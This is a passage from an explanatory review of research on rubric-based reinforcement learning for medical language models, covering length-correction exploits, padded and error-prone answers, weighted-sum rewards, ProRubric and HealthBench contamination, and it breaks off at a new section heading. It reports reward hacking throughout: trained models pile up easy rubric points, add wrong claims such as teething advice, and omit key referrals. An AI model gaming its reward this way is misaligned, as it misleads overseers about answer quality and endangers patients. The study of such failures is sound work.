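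Dubois and colleagues also attacked their own method. They cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression then attributed the losses to the answers' short length, raising the win rate from an uncorrected 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length term reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure. The tactic is similar to staying silent on hard questions, and its success suggests that anyone who optimises against a known length correction can find a way to exploit it.

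### Current scores

The table gives adjusted scores from OpenAI's April and August 2026 system cards, with unadjusted scores in brackets.

| Model | HealthBench | Hard | Consensus | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.7 (63.1) | 34.7 (41.6) | 95.6 (96.0) | 46.2 (51.0) |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.9 (64.2) | 25.4 (41.4) | 95.0 (95.8) | 39.6 (48.0) |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.0 (55.7) | 29.1 (30.3) | 96.3 (96.4) | 48.1 (51.9) |
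| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 (58.4) | 31.5 (33.8) | 95.6 (95.7) | 51.8 (57.2) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | 53.3 (50.7) | 28.7 (24.9) | 94.8 (94.6) | 44.1 (46.8) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | 55.0 (52.1) | 31.4 (27.1) | 95.5 (95.3) | 54.0 (56.6) |

GPT-5, the oldest model in the table, has the highest adjusted score on both the full set and Hard. Only Professional shows clear progress, from 46.2 for GPT-5 to 54.0 for the August version of Sol, and the adjustment makes that gain larger. The August models replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, so they may have used less reasoning than the others, which would make their HealthBench scores look worse.

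LLM Reference, a website that tracks benchmark results, lists the separate July release of GPT-5.6 Sol at 60.5 on Professional. It marks this score as not comparable with the HealthBench scores in Anthropic's system cards but gives no reason. Differences in the length adjustment, the grader or the scoring code could each shift a score by several points. OpenAI recomputed its older models' scores in April after updating its code, so their launch-day scores aren't comparable with the recomputed ones either.

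## Criteria that reward inclusion more than they penalise error

A length adjustment deducts the same points for a false sentence as for a true one, and an ordinary rubric often deducts nothing for either. Suppose the reply to the parent of the feverish baby gives the right threshold, tells them to go to the emergency department, and then adds that teething often causes temperatures like this. Teething doesn't explain 38.5 °C in a three-week-old, and a parent who thinks it does may stay at home. But no criterion in the infant-fever rubric mentions teething, so even a perfect grader would leave the score unchanged.

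The second half of the paper by Mahmoud and colleagues is about this kind of gaming, in which an answer meets a checklist that omits part of what makes an answer good. It concentrates on the medical model trained with the strong grader. That grader's scores stayed close to the panel's throughout training, so grading mistakes can explain only a small part of what the team found.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

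The panel of three language models compared this model's final answers with the untrained model's on 500 test questions. The judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% when they judged without one.

Both methods produced a clear majority on 432 of the questions. On 304 of these (70%), the panel chose the trained model when grading with the rubric and the untrained model when grading without it. The opposite happened on only eight.

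In the rubric-free comparison, each judge also rated the answers from 1 to 7 on five dimensions and gave an overall score. The table shows the panel's average ratings. The last column shows the changes the team found when it repeated the comparison on HealthBench questions.

| Dimension | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
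| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges rated the trained model's answers higher for completeness but lower for factual correctness, conciseness, relevance and overall quality. The answers were also slightly less safe.

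The reversal is much weaker on HealthBench. Among questions where the panel had a clear majority both with and without the rubric, it preferred the trained model on 68% with the rubric and the untrained model on 57% without it. The answers had also grown less, to 1.7 times their original length, compared with 2.8 times on the team's own test questions. Still, the model had gained about ten points on HealthBench, yet the panel rated its answers there slightly worse overall than before training.

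The overall rating fell more after training with the weak grader than with the strong one, by 2.26 compared with 0.95 in medicine and by 1.65 compared with 0.31 in science. (These figures seem to come from one of the judges, GPT-5.4, which would explain why 0.95 differs from the panel's 1.02.) The strong grader prevented more than half of the decline in medicine and about four-fifths of it in science. Even so, the science model trained with the strong grader won only 37.6% of its rubric-free comparisons with the untrained model.

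The weak grader also led to the longest answers, at 4.1 times the original length in medicine. This makes sense if a lenient grader gives credit for near misses, because each extra sentence is then more likely to earn points.

### What the criteria pay for

Mahmoud and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the training rubrics mostly reward including things. They had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 rubrics. An answer meets a presence-based criterion by including something, and an absence-based criterion by being correct or leaving something out. The table gives the paper's figures for each category, with an invented example from the infant-fever case. The last two columns show the point-weighted percentage of criteria in each category that the untrained and trained models met.

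| Category | Example | Share of weight | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence: topic | Discusses fever in newborns | 3.3% | 35.0 | 58.4 |
| Presence: list | Names at least three warning signs | 17.9% | 28.0 | 46.1 |
| Presence: specific claim | States that 38 °C or more is a fever at this age | 49.4% | 21.1 | 33.7 |
| Presence: safety notice | Advises the parent to contact a doctor | 8.4% | 25.6 | 60.4 |
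| Presence: style | Uses plain language | 11.3% | 54.2 | 59.9 |
| Absence: correctness | Contains no medically incorrect statements | 3.6% | 36.2 | 39.1 |
| Absence: constraint | Does not suggest a cold bath | 5.0% | 59.4 | 53.0 |

Presence-based criteria carry 90.2% of the weight and absence-based criteria 8.6%. The remaining 1.1% fits neither group. During training, the share of presence-based criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence-based criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

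These weights give a model little reason to avoid errors. Before training, meeting every absence-based criterion would have added about 4 points to its score out of 100, compared with about 65 for meeting every presence-based criterion. After training, the score had risen by about 13.4 points on presence-based criteria and fallen by about 0.2 on absence-based ones, so the loss barely affected the reward.

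The imbalance is hard to avoid because a physician writing a rubric can list the facts a worried parent needs but can't foresee every false or distracting statement a model might add, such as the one about teething. HealthBench is less lopsided, partly because it has criteria with negative points. Presence-based criteria carry 76.1% of its weight and absence-based criteria 22.5%. The same trained model met 8.7 points more of the presence-based criteria and 0.3 points fewer of the absence-based ones.

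Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same split with a different training grader. Their rubric-trained model met 35.3% of presence-based criteria, up from 20.3%, and 37.2% of absence-based criteria, down from 40.4%.

The category figures also complicate the explanation. More than half the weight of the presence-based criteria is for specific claims, such as the fever threshold, which a parent needs to know, so these criteria aren't necessarily superficial. Satisfaction of the correctness criteria rose slightly during training, by 2.9 points on the training rubrics and 4.7 on HealthBench, and only satisfaction of the constraints fell. The panel therefore saw a small improvement in correctness when it applied the rubric and a clear decline when it rated factual correctness without one. Part of the discrepancy may come from how the rubric-free judges scored errors.

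### More claims and more wrong claims

During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Both the number of factual claims and the number of incorrect ones rose.

Mahmoud and colleagues tested whether the criteria were related to this by comparing answers to the same question at eight checkpoints. They subtracted each question's average from its values so that the comparison shows only changes during training. Otherwise, hard questions would distort the result, because models meet fewer criteria and make more mistakes on them.

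Among answers to the same question, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (correlation 0.53) and to contain more claims (0.44), including more incorrect ones (0.20). Answers that met more absence-based criteria were not longer and tended to contain slightly fewer incorrect claims (−0.08). On HealthBench, the correlations with presence-based criteria were weaker, at 0.17 for all claims and 0.07 for incorrect ones.

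The share of claims that were wrong was almost uncorrelated with presence-based satisfaction (−0.01). The model probably made more mistakes because it made more claims, not because each claim became less reliable.

This affects how to read the drop in factual correctness, because the rubric-free judges score it by counting errors. They are instructed to give a 5 to an answer with one or two incorrect claims and a 3 to an answer with three or four. Suppose 4% of a model's claims are wrong. An answer with 25 claims then contains one error on average and scores about 5. An answer 2.8 times as long, with 70 claims, contains nearly three errors on average and scores close to 3, even though the model's error rate hasn't changed. Longer answers alone could therefore explain the fall from 4.85 to 4.00.

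Counting errors, rather than measuring their rate, is still reasonable in medicine because one false sentence about teething can lead the parent to keep the baby at home, however many true sentences surround it. The extra text can also be useless. In an example printed by Ryu and colleagues, a user asked whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The rubric-trained model answered, signed off as "Qwen", and then began again. It recommended the same three antihistamines in four separate lists and added the symptoms of a severe allergic reaction. The first list would earn any points for naming an antihistamine, but nothing in an ordinary rubric discourages the other three.

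### How far to trust judging without a rubric

The reversal shows gaming only if the rubric-free judges are better than the rubric at recognising a good answer. Their instructions are to pay special attention to factual correctness and to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible for medical answers, but it is not neutral, because it penalises the type of answer that rubric training produces.

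Ryu and colleagues' results suggest that such instructions can greatly affect the outcome. They first used Mahmoud's rubric-free instructions, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, then instructions from another paper. One of their experimental models beat the untrained model in 20.7% of comparisons under the first set and 88.6% under the second. Another went from 14.3% to 65.2%. Both models wrote about 6,700 characters per answer, nearly three times as much as the untrained model, so the second set evidently did not penalise length much. The team left the models trained on the ordinary rubric score out of the second test because they had done so badly in the first. It is therefore still unknown whether the reversal would hold under different instructions.

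*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), from another research group, offers some independent support for this in medicine. The group trained a different small model, Qwen3-4B, on the same collection of medical rubrics. Two rubric-free judges from different companies both preferred the untrained model, one in 65.7% of comparisons and the other in 93.6%, averaged over three training runs. In science, however, one of these judges preferred the untrained model in 90.3% of comparisons and the other in only 1.2%. Because judges can disagree this much, a rubric-free win rate from a single judge is weak evidence.

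Clinicians might not share the panel's dislike of long answers. In *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians put their own questions to two anonymous models and chose the better reply. They explained 153 of their 1,571 choices, citing depth and detail in about a third of the explanations and accuracy in about a fifth. The preferred answers had a median length of 4,386 characters and the rejected ones 3,804, but length no longer predicted the choice after the analysis controlled for formatting and model strength. Mahmoud's untrained model wrote answers of about 2,100 characters, much shorter than even the rejected ones. The two studies used different models and questions, but a clinician who wants a full list of treatment options could easily prefer the trained model's answer.

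Clinicians' preferences don't measure safety either. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) collected 26,804 blinded choices from more than 700 clinicians, who also rated the answers on separate criteria. In the 5,168 comparisons with complete data, length, clarity and completeness predicted the choice slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did, with a pseudo-R² (a measure of how well a model fits the choices) of 0.588 against 0.551. The two groups overlap considerably, since together they reach only 0.731. The paper calls the first three "surface" features, but that label doesn't fit completeness, because leaving out a warning sign is a clinical failing.

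The clinicians rarely chose an answer they had rated as less accurate (2.1% of comparisons), but in 39.0% the chosen answer was no more accurate than the other. The longer answers also failed on accuracy about twice as often as the shorter ones (49.6% against 24.1%). Some of that difference probably reflects harder cases, since Elhassan and colleagues did not give every model the same questions. A clinician can notice some of these errors that a parent reading about teething would probably miss, so an answer that suits a doctor may still be the wrong one for a patient.

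### Changing the criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues concede that their evidence is correlational and does not establish why the answers got worse. As next steps, they propose giving some kinds of criteria more weight, adding criteria that penalise specific failings, and updating the rubrics during training.

Ryu and colleagues ran three such experiments, using the same starting model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the same medical questions. In one, they had a language model raise the weights of the absence-based criteria. In another, they added two general criteria to every rubric, requiring that every part of the answer be necessary and that every claim be correct. In a third, they used an earlier method that adds new criteria at every training step by comparing the model's current answers with the untrained model's. They also tried a new reward that combines the rubric score with the share of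 sentences that are both necessary and correct. The win rates below are against the untrained model, using Mahmoud's rubric-free instructions.

| Training reward | Win rate, team's test questions | Win rate, HealthBench | Average length, team's test questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rubric score | 3.1% | 7.1% | 9,195 |
| More weight on absence-based criteria | 8.5% | 6.3% | 9,106 |
| Two general criteria added | 4.3% | 18.5% | 8,457 |
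| New criteria added at every training step | 10.6% | 22.1% | 8,736 |
| Rubric score combined with share of necessary, correct sentences | 68.0% | 74.1% | 3,533 |

Shifting the weights hardly helped, which counts against the simplest version of Mahmoud's explanation, that the balance of points alone is to blame. But reweighting can't penalise a failing that no criterion covers. Adding criteria during training could fill such gaps, but the model trained that way still lost most of its comparisons. An answer with one mistake fails a yes-or-no criterion such as "every claim is correct", just as an answer with ten does. If all 16 answers in a training group contain a mistake, they all fail and the model learns nothing from that criterion. A reward that counts sentences still separates the better answers from the worse ones, which may be why it worked.

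The combined reward's success supports the broader idea that answers get worse when training does not penalise useless or incorrect content. Some of the 68.0% surely comes from the similarity between the reward and the judge's instructions, since both favour short, correct answers. But the judge also rated this model well above the untrained one for completeness (5.73 against 4.83) and only slightly below it for factual correctness (4.81 against 4.90). Training can evidently make answers more complete without the loss of accuracy that Mahmoud and colleagues found.

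*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers a rival explanation, that the problem comes from adding up the points and not from the criteria themselves. To test which explanation is right, researchers would need to train several models from the same starting point, with the same questions and grader. One set of models would differ only in the share of absence-based criteria, from perhaps 10% to 50%, and another only in how the reward combines the verdicts. Each version would need several training runs. Clinicians who don't know which model wrote which answer would then mark false and dangerous claims and choose the answer they would want a patient to receive. Answers to questions from clinicians would be compared separately.

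If missing penalties are the cause, false claims should become rarer as the absence-based share rises. If adding up the scores is the cause, the models in the first set should all do about equally badly, while those in the second should differ. If the rubric-free judges simply dislike long answers, the clinicians should prefer the ordinary rubric-trained model to the untrained one, at least for their own questions.

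## Weighted sums that let easy criteria offset a missed decision

Suppose two models answer the parent of the feverish three-week-old. The first writes only "Take him to an emergency department now" and earns 10 of the 23 positive points, a score of 0.43. The second states the fever threshold, asks about feeding and advises against cold baths, but never mentions the hospital. It earns 13 points, or 0.57. The checklist gives the most points to emergency care, the advice the parent needed, and the grader makes no mistakes. The worse reply still scores higher because the three easier items are worth more points combined.

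Decision theorists call such a rule compensatory because strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on another. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) contrasts this with a non-compensatory rule, under which failing any critical criterion limits the whole result. Rubric training mostly uses compensatory rules, and *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes summing or averaging the grader's scores as the default.

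Giving the referral 20 points would put the first reply ahead, by 20/33 to 13/33. But training rubrics are often much longer. One, for a patient with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, has 32 criteria worth 233 points in total. Listing urgent warning signs earns 10 of those points, about 4%. An answer that leaves them out can make up the loss by stating that the pains followed the accident (8 points) and naming whiplash as a common injury (7 points).

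### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

That rubric comes from *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, which tested what a model learns from such a sum. The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on medical questions from *RubricHub* (2026), which Mahmoud and colleagues also used. Each rubric had around 30 criteria, all with positive points. The training grader was a Doubao model, and the main runs used GRPO for 300 steps, with three random seeds per set-up.

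DeepSeek-V4-Pro then gave the models' answers to HealthBench conversations two rubric scores. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's own criteria for the full set. Appropriateness is the score on the 34 Consensus criteria, which include whether an answer recommends emergency care with the right urgency and whether it seeks missing facts. The training reward used neither set of criteria.

Training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, which would look like a success on its own, but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger model's appropriateness also fell, from 62.5 to 29.5.

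Stopping training early would not have helped much. In a repeat of the smaller model's training, appropriateness dropped from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. The team saved checkpoints only every 50 steps, so it could have missed a brief early improvement.

One of the shortest HealthBench conversations consists of the message "My baby has a fever." It has two Consensus criteria. One requires the answer to recommend care urgently enough without being alarmist or including so much text that it distracts the parent from seeking help. The other requires it to ask for the facts that determine whether this is an emergency, or to explain what to do in each likely case. The model trained on the weighted sum wrote 10,890 characters and failed both. A model trained with the team's alternative reward, described below, wrote 5,277 characters and met both. The team chose this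 example because it is clear, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

### What the reward paid for before training

To check the incentive directly, the team also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 training questions and measured how much each edit changed the reward on a 100-point scale. Naming a checklist item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, and adding relevant but unrequested material raised it by 22.7. Removing the answer's key advice lowered it by 0.9 points, a change no larger than the one from paraphrasing the answer (+1.1).

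One bare mention would therefore gain eight times as many points as dropping the key advice loses. The omission loses so few points partly because one criterion in a list of 30 is usually worth only a few. The untrained answers may also have given the key advice more than once, or too vaguely to earn credit. Naming only the general topic did not raise the score (−0.4), so earning points did require some specific content.

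### Changing one thing at a time

To find the cause of the decline, the team retrained the smaller model with one change at a time. The table gives the main results, averaged over three seeds except for the untrained model.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
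| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but barely improved their appropriateness. The shorter answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this control doesn't rule out length as part of the problem.

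For the reweighted version, the team tripled the points for criteria tagged as critical, gave no points for formatting or duplicate criteria, and deducted points for needless tests. If all the criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5% of the points to about 38%, so the other criteria would still have made up most of the score. This fits Ryu and colleagues' finding that moving weight to absence-based criteria hardly helped.

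A KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point, worked only at its strongest setting. Appropriateness then recovered to 49.3, but the model lost two-thirds of its coverage gain. At the two weaker settings, appropriateness stayed between 25 and 28.

The last three rows change how the reward combines the criteria. In the word-for-word version, the grader saw the original criteria in small groups and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost. Letting the grader read the whole checklist and give one rating from 1 to 10 recovered 10.7. Gunjal and colleagues also found that an overall rating beat a weighted sum, and they warned that fixed sums "can be brittle". Answers from the overall-rating runs were only 9% shorter than those from the weighted-sum runs, so length alone can't explain the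 improvement.

The team also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. It used about 26,000 answers from RubricHub, each the best of six by rubric score. The fine-tuned model reached an appropriateness of 66.3, above the untrained model, which shows that exposure to these questions and rubric-selected answers isn't harmful in itself. The team goes further and concludes that the data do harm only when they are used as an additive reward. But choosing the best of six answers is a much weaker form of optimisation than 300 steps of reinforcement learning, and the example answers may have been better than anything Qwen3-4B could write.

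### ProRubric

The team's own method, ProRubric, rewrites each checklist before training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro sorts the criteria into two to five blocks, describes what a good answer achieves in each block, and adds a failure clause saying what would make an answer fail it. A block is worth the total points of its criteria. If $W_k$ is the weight of block $k$, $z_j$ is 1 when the answer meets criterion $j$, and $f_k$ is 1 when the failure clause applies, the idea is

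$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_kD_k}{\sum_k W_k}\qquad\text{with}\qquad D_k=(1-f_k)\prod_{j\in k}z_j$$

In practice the grader reads the rewritten description and decides $D_k$ in a single verdict.

In an ordinary sum of positive criteria, an extra sentence that meets criterion $j$ always raises the score by $w_j$ divided by the total points. In ProRubric, it adds nothing while another requirement in the same block is missing, and meeting the last missing requirement adds the weight of the whole block.

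Leaving aside the penalty for a drug dose, the infant-fever checklist could have two blocks. The first, on urgency, contains the referral (10 points) and the fever threshold (5). The second, on care on the way to the hospital, contains the feeding question (5) and the cold-bath advice (3). The second block's failure clause applies if the reply offers home care in place of a hospital visit.

| Reply contains | Weighted sum | Blocks only | Blocks with failure clause |
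|---|---|---|---|
| Referral only | 0.43 | 0 | 0 |
| Everything except the referral | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Referral and threshold | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| All four items | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Adding the referral to the reply that lacks it now raises the score from 0 to 1, compared with a gain of 0.43 under the sum. Adding cold-bath advice to the reply that gives only the referral does not change the score, compared with a gain of 0.13 under the sum.

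But all-or-nothing blocks alone don't fix the problem in the opening example, because they also need sensible requirements. The bare referral loses all its points because it doesn't state the threshold, while the reply that keeps the baby at home still earns 0.35. With the failure clause, both replies score zero, although one gets the baby to hospital.

ProRubric's version of the car-accident rubric has the same weakness. An answer fails the emergency block if it doesn't tell the patient to avoid food and drink, so a clear instruction to go to hospital could earn nothing. The score is still a sum across blocks, and the emergency block is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer that failed it and passed the other three would score 0.75.

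*KWBench* (2026), a benchmark for professional work outside medicine, uses a stricter rule that gives an answer zero if it fails any mandatory criterion. Its reasoning is that a financial model with the wrong discount rate has negative value however well it reads. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, apply a similar rule to questions about images, counting additional criteria only if the essential ones are met.

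A threshold on the number of criteria met is less protective. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, proposes a score that gives no credit below a set number of criteria met and partial credit above it. With 30 criteria and a threshold of 10, an answer that met every criterion except the emergency referral would still score 95 out of 100.

Strict gates may also lower scores on ordinary benchmarks. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), whose own method uses dependency graphs between criteria, tested a rule that cancels a criterion's credit when its prerequisite fails. On 500 HealthBench questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 54.6 when trained with this rule and 56.7 when trained with a plain sum. HealthBench also adds up points, so it may favour models trained with a sum. But ProRubric and the word-for-word groups beat the sum on coverage, so non-compensatory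 rewards don't always lower such scores.

ProRubric scores 36.8 on appropriateness, well above the weighted sum's 26.0 but well below the untrained model's 54.1. At 8 billion parameters, the corresponding scores are 45.8, 29.5 and 62.5. The team attributes the remaining gap to the sum across blocks, which still rewards extra material. Results from rubric-free judges conflict on whether ProRubric improved the answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose the untrained model in 33.1% of comparisons with a consistent winner, while GPT-5.6 Luna chose it in 80.2%.

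The details of the method seem to matter less than the decision to stop rewarding each criterion separately. ProRubric with a single block reached 36.9, and a version with partial credit for each block reached 36.3. Removing most of the failure clauses lowered the score to 34.5, a drop about as large as the variation between seeds. The single block made learning harder because, in about two-thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compares, every answer received the same reward.

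ProRubric also worked better with a light KL penalty. At the middle setting, it scored 48.0 on appropriateness and 30.5 on coverage, with answers averaging 4,900 characters. The weighted sum at the same setting scored 27.9 and 27.7, with answers averaging 12,300 characters. For a developer, ProRubric with the penalty is probably a better compromise than ProRubric without it, though it still loses six points of appropriateness.

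### Is the sum to blame, or the missing criteria?

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal they found to rubrics that leave important failings unspecified. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* disputes this, arguing that the medical criteria are not the cause because the same criteria do less harm when the reward combines them differently. The best evidence is the word-for-word groups, which add no new criteria. All three runs that used these groups beat all three runs that used the weighted sum.

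The overall rating is a less clean test because a grader that rates the whole answer can lower the score for a fault that no criterion mentions, which amounts to adding criteria. In the editing experiment, recommending a needless test hardly changed the weighted sum (+0.3) but lowered the overall rating by 4.5 points. ProRubric's failure clauses can also add penalties that the original checklist lacked.

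In another experiment, the team added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. The results support Mahmoud's explanation, and the table shows the effect on appropriateness.

| How the reward combines criteria | Original checklist | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| One overall rating | 36.7 | 44.1 |
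| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

Adding the criterion improved results under the weighted sum by 8.2 points, almost as much as grouping the criteria did, and making both changes helped more than making either one alone. The new criterion still added six or seven points when the sum was no longer used, so the sum is probably not the only cause. If it were, the criterion should have made little difference without it.

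The team doesn't count this criterion as part of ProRubric because it rewards nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria used in the test. It is also imprecise. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro reviewed a sample of the training grader's negative verdicts on the untrained model's answers, it judged 52.0% of them unwarranted. The criterion was worth between a fifth and a half of all the original points combined, and this large weight may be why it helped when the two general criteria in Ryu and colleagues' experiment did not.

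In the editing experiment, removing the key advice lowered the score by only 0.9 points under the weighted sum, 0.8 with the word-for-word groups and 2.2 with ProRubric, so none of these rewards strongly penalizes a missed decision. The points for a bare mention changed more, falling from 7.3 under the weighted sum to −0.3 with the word-for-word groups and 2.2 with ProRubric. The new rewards seem to help mainly by giving fewer points for padding. The opening example shows that a sum can let easy items offset a missed referral, but the experiment gives better evidence that models learn to accumulate easy items.

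The two explanations are therefore compatible. The weighted sum rewards every extra mention, and no criterion in the checklist penalizes the added length. Changing how the criteria combine recovered between 32% and 38% of the lost appropriateness in the smaller model, so most of the loss must have other causes or come from the part of the sum that remains. Ryu and colleagues' reward directly penalizes unnecessary and incorrect sentences, but they used a different model and judge, so only a direct comparison could show which remedy works better.

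### Science, dialogue and writing

The team repeated the experiment in three other domains, with a broader measure of appropriateness. They used four criteria to judge whether an answer dealt with the main request first, suited the user's situation, left out unhelpful material and separated supported claims from uncertain ones. The table shows the change from the untrained model, and what two of the edits scored under the weighted sum before training.

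| Domain | Change with weighted sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Answers worsened most in medicine, which is also where merely mentioning what a criterion asked for raised the reward most. Science criteria often require a derivation, and a model can't meet them just by naming it. Of the 300 naming edits, 195 left the science reward unchanged. Science answers still got worse by this measure, probably because the reward favored extra material that was correct but unnecessary. Grouping the science criteria without changing their wording recovered little, while ProRubric's rewritten blocks recovered 7.5 points. In science, the wording of the criteria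 evidently matters as well as how they are combined.

The writing results don't fit the theory well. The writing rubric gave almost as much credit for unrequested material as the medical one, yet the answers improved. Longer stories may be better, or the model may have worked the additions into the text instead of appending them. The team leaves the question open. The domains also differ in the number and type of their criteria, so four domains are too few to separate the effect of the task from that of the rubric.

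Users can also want breadth. On ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions that rewards thorough coverage, the weighted sum beat ProRubric by 62.9 to 61.1 at the smaller size. This helps explain why the two rubric-free judges differed so much on science answers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in 262 of 300 comparisons, even though almost none of the answers it preferred passed its own test for unhelpful material. The extra completeness apparently outweighed the added length in its verdicts, but not in GPT-5.6 Luna's. A clinician reviewing the literature might also prefer the longer, more complete answers, though a parent with a sick baby probably wouldn't.

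### How far to trust the appropriateness score

Three graders agree that the weighted sum made medical answers less appropriate, but not on how much.

| Grader | Untrained | Weighted sum | Grouped word for word | One overall rating | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 34.9 | 36.7 | 36.8 |
| Doubao-lite | 78.0 | 69.8 | 73.9 | 77.8 | 75.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 22.4 | 21.6 | 20.3 |

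The loss is 8 points instead of 28 by Doubao-lite's verdicts, and the overall rating avoids nearly all of it. Doubao-lite comes from the same family as the training grader, so it may share the weaknesses that training exploited. Doubao-lite accepted but DeepSeek rejected 27.5% of the positive Consensus criteria for the untrained model, and between 44% and 46% for the models trained on the weighted sum. Some of the damage may therefore come from the training grader accepting too many criteria, a third explanation, separate from the disputed roles of weighted sums and missing criteria.

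DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a reasonable grader but not an expert one. Its agreement score on physicians' HealthBench verdicts was 0.62 (1 is perfect agreement), close to the average physician's 0.65. It did worse on conversations that called for complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). It also wrote ProRubric's blocks, which could bias it towards the models trained on them. This bias is probably small, because when the team had Doubao-lite write the blocks, the appropriateness score for the same seed was 38.1 instead of 39.8.

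The untrained model is a questionable standard for good medical advice. Of the 34 Consensus criteria, 19 concern emergency referrals, uncertainty or missing context. A cautious reply such as "This could be serious, so a doctor should see him. How old is he?" could meet several of these with little medical information. The untrained model's low coverage would be consistent with such replies, and some of its lead in appropriateness may reflect caution more than skill.

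The fine-tuned model is a more useful comparison because it scored about the same as ProRubric on HealthBench (35.1 versus 34.7), while its appropriateness was almost 30 points higher. A model can therefore cover that much of the checklist without answering less appropriately. But fine-tuning made the model worse in other ways, including a drop of 5.7 points on the MedQA exam questions. No physicians compared the trained models' answers, so it is unknown whether the fine-tuned model, ProRubric or the untrained model would serve patients best.

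## Tuning models to a public medical benchmark

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained a model once against a fixed reward and studied the result. Developers, however, usually train many versions, run each on a public benchmark such as HealthBench, keep the changes that raise the score and publish the best result. The benchmark can then influence the model even if none of the benchmark's conversations appear in the training data.

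Suppose the conversation about the feverish three-week-old were part of HealthBench. A model might do well on it because its training data contained that conversation and its checklist, which researchers call contamination. It might have been trained on other conversations with nearly identical criteria, such as "asks about feeding", or graded during training by GPT-4.1, which also grades the benchmark. Or its developer might have tried 30 versions and reported the one that happened to ask about feeding. Only contamination breaks the usual rule that test data must stay out of training, and all four can happen without anyone intending to mislead.

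### Test conversations in the training data

HealthBench's conversations and rubrics are public, so a developer can train on them deliberately or by accident, through data collected from the web. In *ClinAlign*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of deliberate training. They split HealthBench at random into 3,000 training questions and 2,000 test questions. GPT-5.1 wrote three answers to each training question, using the rubric and a physician's ideal answer. They then trained a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, to imitate these 9,000 answers.

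The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3 to about 52, while its score on the test questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. A developer who trained this way and tested on all 5,000 conversations would report a score about 6 points higher, even though the model would answer new questions no better. The experiment covers one small model and one training method. Accidental exposure to a few web pages would presumably have a much smaller effect.

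Several groups openly train on one part of HealthBench and test on another. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses 4,000 conversations for training and the other 1,000 for testing. The two parts share themes and a style of criteria, so a model can learn what HealthBench's physicians tend to ask for, even though this isn't contamination.

Results from Gunjal and colleagues suggest that training on a benchmark's own questions can increase the measured gain from rubrics. When they trained on their own medical questions, rubric training had a relative advantage of up to 31% over training with rubric-free ratings. When they trained on HealthBench questions and tested on 1,000 others from the benchmark, the advantage was 50% (35.9 against 23.9).

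### Criteria that resemble the benchmark's

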